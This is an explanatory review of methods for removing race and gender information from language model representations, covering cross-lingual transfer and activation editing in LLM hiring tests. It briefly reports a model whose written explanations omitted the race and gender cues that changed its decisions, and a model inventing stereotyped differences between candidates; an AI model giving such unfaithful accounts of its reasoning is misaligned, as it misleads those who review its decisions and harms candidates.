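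Sentence preferences, like word associations, are weak evidence of how a model makes decisions. Shao and colleagues fitted SentenceDebias on English and tested it on the biographies. With multilingual BERT, it narrowed the TPR gap by 2.4 points in German and 0.5 in French, but with Llama 3.1 the gap widened by 0.2 points in German and 1.0 in French.

### Languages outside Europe

Zhou and Lu tested transfer from English to Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian. They used XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual encoder, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two sentences in each pair, regardless of which scored higher. SentenceDebias fitted on English reduced this gap by 22% in English, 38% in Chinese, 24% in Russian, 34% in Thai and 23% in Indonesian. Two methods that retrain the model on English text reduced it by 10% to 13% in English but only 3% to 6% in the other languages.

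These are encouraging figures for languages so different from English, but a low bias score can also result from poor comprehension. Zhou and Lu give this explanation for Qwen 2.5's low score of 13 in Thai, compared with 26 in Chinese, since the model doesn't officially support Thai. A model with poor comprehension of two sentences will score them alike. Subtracting a direction could lower the bias score in the same way, by making the model worse at distinguishing Thai sentences in general.

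Some methods need different word pairs in different languages. Bengali uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a developer can't find a gender direction by comparing the two. In *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021) used pairs such as "husband" and "wife" instead. They report that their method reduced bias in word vectors and predicted occupations in their study of Hindi, Bengali and Telugu.

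The researchers found no suitable biographies in these languages on Common Crawl, so they machine-translated English ones. Their results therefore describe people with English-language biographies, who may differ from the people an Indian recruiter would meet. Translation can also add gender cues that were missing from the English, because Hindi verbs often mark gender. If the researchers removed names and pronouns before translating, the translation system would have had to guess many of the verb endings.

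A bias score can improve while the quality of the word vectors falls, as an experiment with Turkish shows. Turkish has no grammatical gender and a single pronoun for "he", "she" and "it". When Zhao and colleagues aligned English word vectors with Turkish ones, so that words with similar meanings would be close together, measured gender bias in English fell by 29%. But the aligned vectors matched English words to the right translations only 53% of the time, compared with 79% to 83% for Spanish, German and French.

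### Borrowed categories and test sentences

Translated test sentences can lose the stereotype they are meant to test. In one English pair that Peng and colleagues reproduce, one sentence calls Greg a successful marijuana entrepreneur and the other says the same of Cynthia. The German version leaves out the marijuana and renames the two Gregor and Magdalena. It also calls Magdalena "ein erfolgreicher Entrepreneur", which is masculine. A German writer would probably use a feminine form for a woman, so a model might prefer the sentence about Gregor only because the grammar fits better.

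Demographic categories can fit another language just as badly. The hate speech data labels authors as white or non-white, and as from the United States or elsewhere. For Portuguese speakers, the difference between Brazil and Portugal may matter more. In the Polish test data, the smaller racial group accounts for 29% of the tweets, which is surprisingly high whether that group is white or non-white, so the labels need checking. For Indian languages, Zhou and Lu point to earlier research on caste, which American tests don't cover.

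### A check for each language

The firm should go through these steps in every language it uses, even if the task and the encoder stay the same.

1. Ask people who know the language and the country which groups face unfair treatment there, and define the attribute accordingly.
2. Collect texts that people originally wrote in that language and that resemble those the system will receive. If translations are unavoidable, have a native speaker confirm that the meaning survived and that the grammar suits every group.
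3. Count the examples in each combination of group and correct answer, and work out the standard error of the gap. If it is larger than the improvement the firm needs to detect, collect more data first.
4. Fit SAL on that language and compare it with the existing English projection and, if several languages share the system, with IMSAE.
5. Count how often the classifier gives each answer, so that a one-sided classifier doesn't pass with a gap of zero.
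6. If the task depends on grammar, test pairs such as "premiado" and "premiada" to see whether the system still tells them apart.
7. If other people will receive the vectors, train separate probes for each language.

An English projection is reasonable to try when labels are scarce, but the firm still needs labels in the new language to test whether it works. If there are too few, the firm should treat the system as untested in that language and have people review its decisions there.

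## Removing attributes inside large language models

The methods described so far remove an attribute from one vector per text and then usually retrain a classifier on the results. A recruiting firm that uses a large language model may have neither a single vector per résumé nor a separate classifier. It can give the model a résumé, ask whether to interview the candidate, and treat the model's next word, "Yes" or "No", as the decision.

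A large language model computes a vector, called an activation, for every token at every layer. Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, has 48 layers, so a résumé of 1,000 tokens produces 48,000 activations. Each layer can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the firm removes gender only from the last token's activation at layer 10, layer 11 can copy it back from the tokens of the candidate's name.

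There is also no last layer to retrain, so the layers after the edit keep the weights they learned from unedited activations. An edit that produces unusual activations can therefore ruin the answers. Those layers also can't learn to use the remaining traces of gender unless someone trains the model further. For the firm's own decisions, this makes the adversary a fixed in-house classifier, the easiest kind to handle.

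### Moving activations to the midpoint

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed race and gender from four open models with affine concept editing. They argue that older methods such as LEACE require attribute labels for individual tokens, which makes them hard to apply to these models. Their procedure needs only two sets of texts for each attribute.

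1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants. At each layer, average the activations over all tokens, which gives one average per group, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation. Rescale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
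4. While the model processes a new résumé, replace every activation v, at every layer and token, with v − (v·u − b)u.

Every activation then has the same value, b, along u. The edit for gender uses its own direction and midpoint.

Suppose the average activation is (13, 12) for one group and (7, 8) for the other, and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (3, 4), and rescaling that to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 17.4 and 10.6 along this direction, so the midpoint is 14. The table compares the edit with deletion, which sets the value along the direction to zero.

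| Group | Average before | After deletion | After moving to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (13, 12) | (2.56, −1.92) | (10.96, 9.28) |
| Second | (7, 8) | (0.64, −0.48) | (9.04, 10.72) |

Deletion moves both groups far from the values around 10 that the later layers received in training, while the midpoint edit keeps them close. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks found that deletion worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral models but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the reason.

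Both edits leave a difference of (1.92, −1.44) between the two averages, a third of the original distance, because the scaling in step 2 turned the direction away from the line between them. Without the scaling, the averages would coincide, but Karvonen and Marks found that scaling reduced the damage to Gemma-3. LEACE also rescales the vectors, but it reverses the scaling before subtracting. The edit as Karvonen and Marks describe it therefore lacks LEACE's guarantee against linear classifiers, even on the texts used to fit the edit.

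### Hiring tests with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and varied the name and pronouns on each to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

The instructions worked in this simple test. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was below two points in all four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With details from Meta, the gap grew to 10.3 points in Gemma-3 12B and 11.6 in Mistral Small 24B. It was between 6 and 9 points in three commercial models, GPT-4o,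 Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages on diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, but the gaps in the commercial models stayed about as large.

When commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the average race gap was less than four points. It rose to between 4.6 and 7.7 points when they were also instructed to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. A firm that relied on reading the explanations would miss this bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It recommended "Tamika Williams" for long experience and leadership but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for a career spent mostly in government and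 the military.

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, because the method needs access to activations. They took the race and gender directions from a separate set of short, invented decision scenarios and applied them to the résumés without refitting. The table shows interview rates with the Meta details, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

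| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 points |

Editing reduced the average race gap to at most 0.6 points in every model. It worked equally well when the prompt described General Motors and included an instruction to be highly selective, a setting where the gaps were between 2.5 and 5.7 points before editing.

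The edit also worked when only a college signalled race. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a White-associated one (Georgetown or Emory). The largest average gap, in Gemma-3 12B, shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1 but reversed to favour the White-associated colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige, but removing a direction learned from other signals of race would be unlikely to eliminate a gap caused by prestige alone.

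### Gaps hidden by averaging

Karvonen and Marks report that editing always brought bias below 2.5%. This is true of the averages over four instructions, but a firm normally uses only one instruction, and gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average. After editing, Mistral's race gaps were 3.2 and 1.8 points in favour of White candidates under two instructions, and 0.9 and 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates under the other two. The net average was 0.6 points in favour of White candidates.

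With a single instruction, the largest gap remaining after editing was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B, up from 3.6 points before editing. In the college test, the same model had a gap of 4.5 points under one instruction. Each group had about 222 decisions, so these gaps amount to 12 and 10 candidates, and chance may explain part of them. A firm should still test the exact prompt it will use.

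### Who gained and who lost

Interview rates can become equal in very different ways. With Mistral, the rate for Black candidates fell by almost 13 points while the rate for White candidates barely moved. With Gemma-3 12B, the rates for both groups ended well above where either had started. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but removing a preference for one group doesn't explain why both groups would do better than the favoured one did before.

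Gemma-3 12B became more lenient in the selective test too. Its instructions were to accept roughly the top 10% of candidates, but it accepted 59% before editing and 74% afterwards. The edit may have changed something besides race and gender, such as how strictly the model judged everyone. In the simple test, where the models had little bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so a check on simple prompts would not have revealed the increase.

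Nobody judged independently which candidates deserved an interview, so the study can't show whether the edited models chose better or worse people. MMLU scores are a poor substitute for those judgments, since Mistral lost only 0.1 points on MMLU but rejected many candidates it had accepted before. A firm that has set a tolerance for lost accuracy would need to have experienced recruiters rate a sample of résumés without names, then compare their ratings with the model's choices before and after editing.

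If the firm has a fixed number of interviews, it can rank candidates by how much more probable the model makes "Yes" than "No", and invite those at the top. Editing the model then doesn't change the number of invitations. The firm has to measure the gap again at the new cutoff, because equal rates at one cutoff don't guarantee equal rates at another.

### A changed prompt format

An earlier study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), found much weaker transfer. It gave two small open models invented university and job applications, with names that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Its bias score compares the four decisions on each set of qualifications. The score is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if, for every set of qualifications, two groups are accepted and two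 are rejected.

Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3, and several other instructions made the model reject every applicant.

To find where the model stored race, Nguyen and Tan searched for a set of directions in its activations that they could swap between two applicants. If swapping them changes the decision in the same way as swapping the applicants' names, the directions probably represent race. The best set for Gemma covered 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and swapping it gave the expected decision about 85% of the time.

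They then replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average over all races. This lowered the bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Deleting the directions worked even better in admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant, much as deletion disabled Gemma-3 in the later study.

The next table shows what happened when they fitted the directions on admissions prompts written as ordinary text and used the averages elsewhere.

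| New setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 65.6% | 69.8% |
| Admissions, as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 40.9% | 3.8% |
| Admissions, race stated openly | 22.3 | 4.8 | 53.6% | 74.1% |

The directions transferred to hiring, but turning the profile into a bulleted list made the model reject almost everyone. The bias score still improved, because almost everyone got the same answer. When the profile stated race openly, replacing the whole activation with an average reduced bias about as well as editing the directions, so the improvement there may have little to do with race. Results were weaker in Llama 3.2 3B, where editing helped in admissions but not in hiring.

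Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and fitted their directions on invented scenarios partly to test whether they would transfer to real résumés. Several differences from Nguyen and Tan's study could explain their greater success. Their models had 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of 2 or 3 billion, and they changed one direction per attribute instead of 500. They also averaged over many scenarios, which may have cancelled out features specific to one prompt format. Nguyen and Tan fitted their directions to the model's decisions, at the last token, so those directions may partly reflect how the model answers that particular prompt. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

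Evidence on whether other methods transfer across tasks is mixed. In *Breaking Down Bias*, removing individual neurons reduced racial bias, but a model treated for financial decisions improved little in commercial ones. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) reports that adjusting the activations of a model that makes predictions from tables could improve fairness across different prediction tasks.

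### Evidence from 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the hiring study on newer models. Later audits support its finding that current models often favour Black and female candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The paper also compared ten such models with their versions from before this training and found that the training had increased all three effects.

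Models differ in which groups they favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that racial bias changes direction between generations of models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which used anonymised résumés in a Singaporean setting, 18 models favoured men with Chinese or Caucasian associations over women with Malay or Indian ones. A firm that moves everyone to a midpoint doesn't need to know in advance which group the model favours, as it would if it pushed scores up or down for one group. It still needs to know which groups to compare, because an edit that covers only Black and White, male and female candidates gives no assurance about disability or about Malay candidates.

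A model can also make equal decisions about two groups while representing them differently inside. In a preliminary study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B and other open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White people. Approval rates were equal, but the average difference between the activations grew through almost all the layers. When the researchers amplified this difference in the middle layers, many decisions changed. They could not trace it to specific features with sparse autoencoders. Gemma-3 12B had a ten-point race gap in the hiring study, so passing a test on one kind of decision is weak evidence about another.

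Removing an internal difference doesn't always remove the bias it seems to cause. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) deleted a gender direction from models that recommend items. The internal difference shrank, but the study concludes that this direction was not the only source of the differences in recommendations.

Hiding race from a model can even increase its bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to behave well represented race less than models without that training when a word such as "black" was ambiguous, and made more stereotyped associations. They suggest that a model that doesn't register race may fail to notice when it should avoid a stereotype. Karvonen and Marks didn't test for this. A firm that uses one model both to screen résumés and to check job adverts for discrimination should probably apply the edit only when screening.

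Newer methods change individual neurons instead of whole directions. *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, 2026) finds the neurons linked to biased answers just before the model chooses its next word, and changes their values. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) temporarily turns neurons down, depending on the conversation, so that the model can still use them later. Both report less bias with performance largely intact. These methods matter for systems that write at length, where bias can appear in descriptions as well as decisions. In one example from *Acmite* (2026), which targets gender bias in generated text, a model broke a tie between two candidates by inventing differences in creativity and analytical ability that followed gender stereotypes.

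### How this bears on the original warning

The hiring study is the best evidence against reading the warning from Shao and colleagues too strictly. One set of directions, learned from invented scenarios, reduced bias in four models, including in tests with details from two companies and with a signal of race absent from the fitting data. Karvonen and Marks recommend that practitioners strongly consider editing instead of relying on prompts alone. That is reasonable advice for a firm that already runs an open model and finds a gap between groups, because the edit is easy to try and to switch off.

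The checks are still necessary despite this advice. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening uses. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rates changed, so the limits on acceptable change have to cover the model's decisions as well as its MMLU score. A bulleted list also affected Gemma 2B, so a firm should repeat its tests whenever it changes the prompt template, even if the wording stays the same.

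Karvonen and Marks measured decisions and never trained a probe on the edited activations, so their results don't show whether the edit protects privacy. Simai and colleagues trained new probes after a related edit in Llama 2, which shifted each activation by the difference between the male and female averages to convert it to the opposite gender. The probes identified the original gender with 93.8% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. The midpoint edit applies one rule to everyone, so it may well leak less information about gender, but a firm that stores activations or passes them to a supplier would have to measure that itself.
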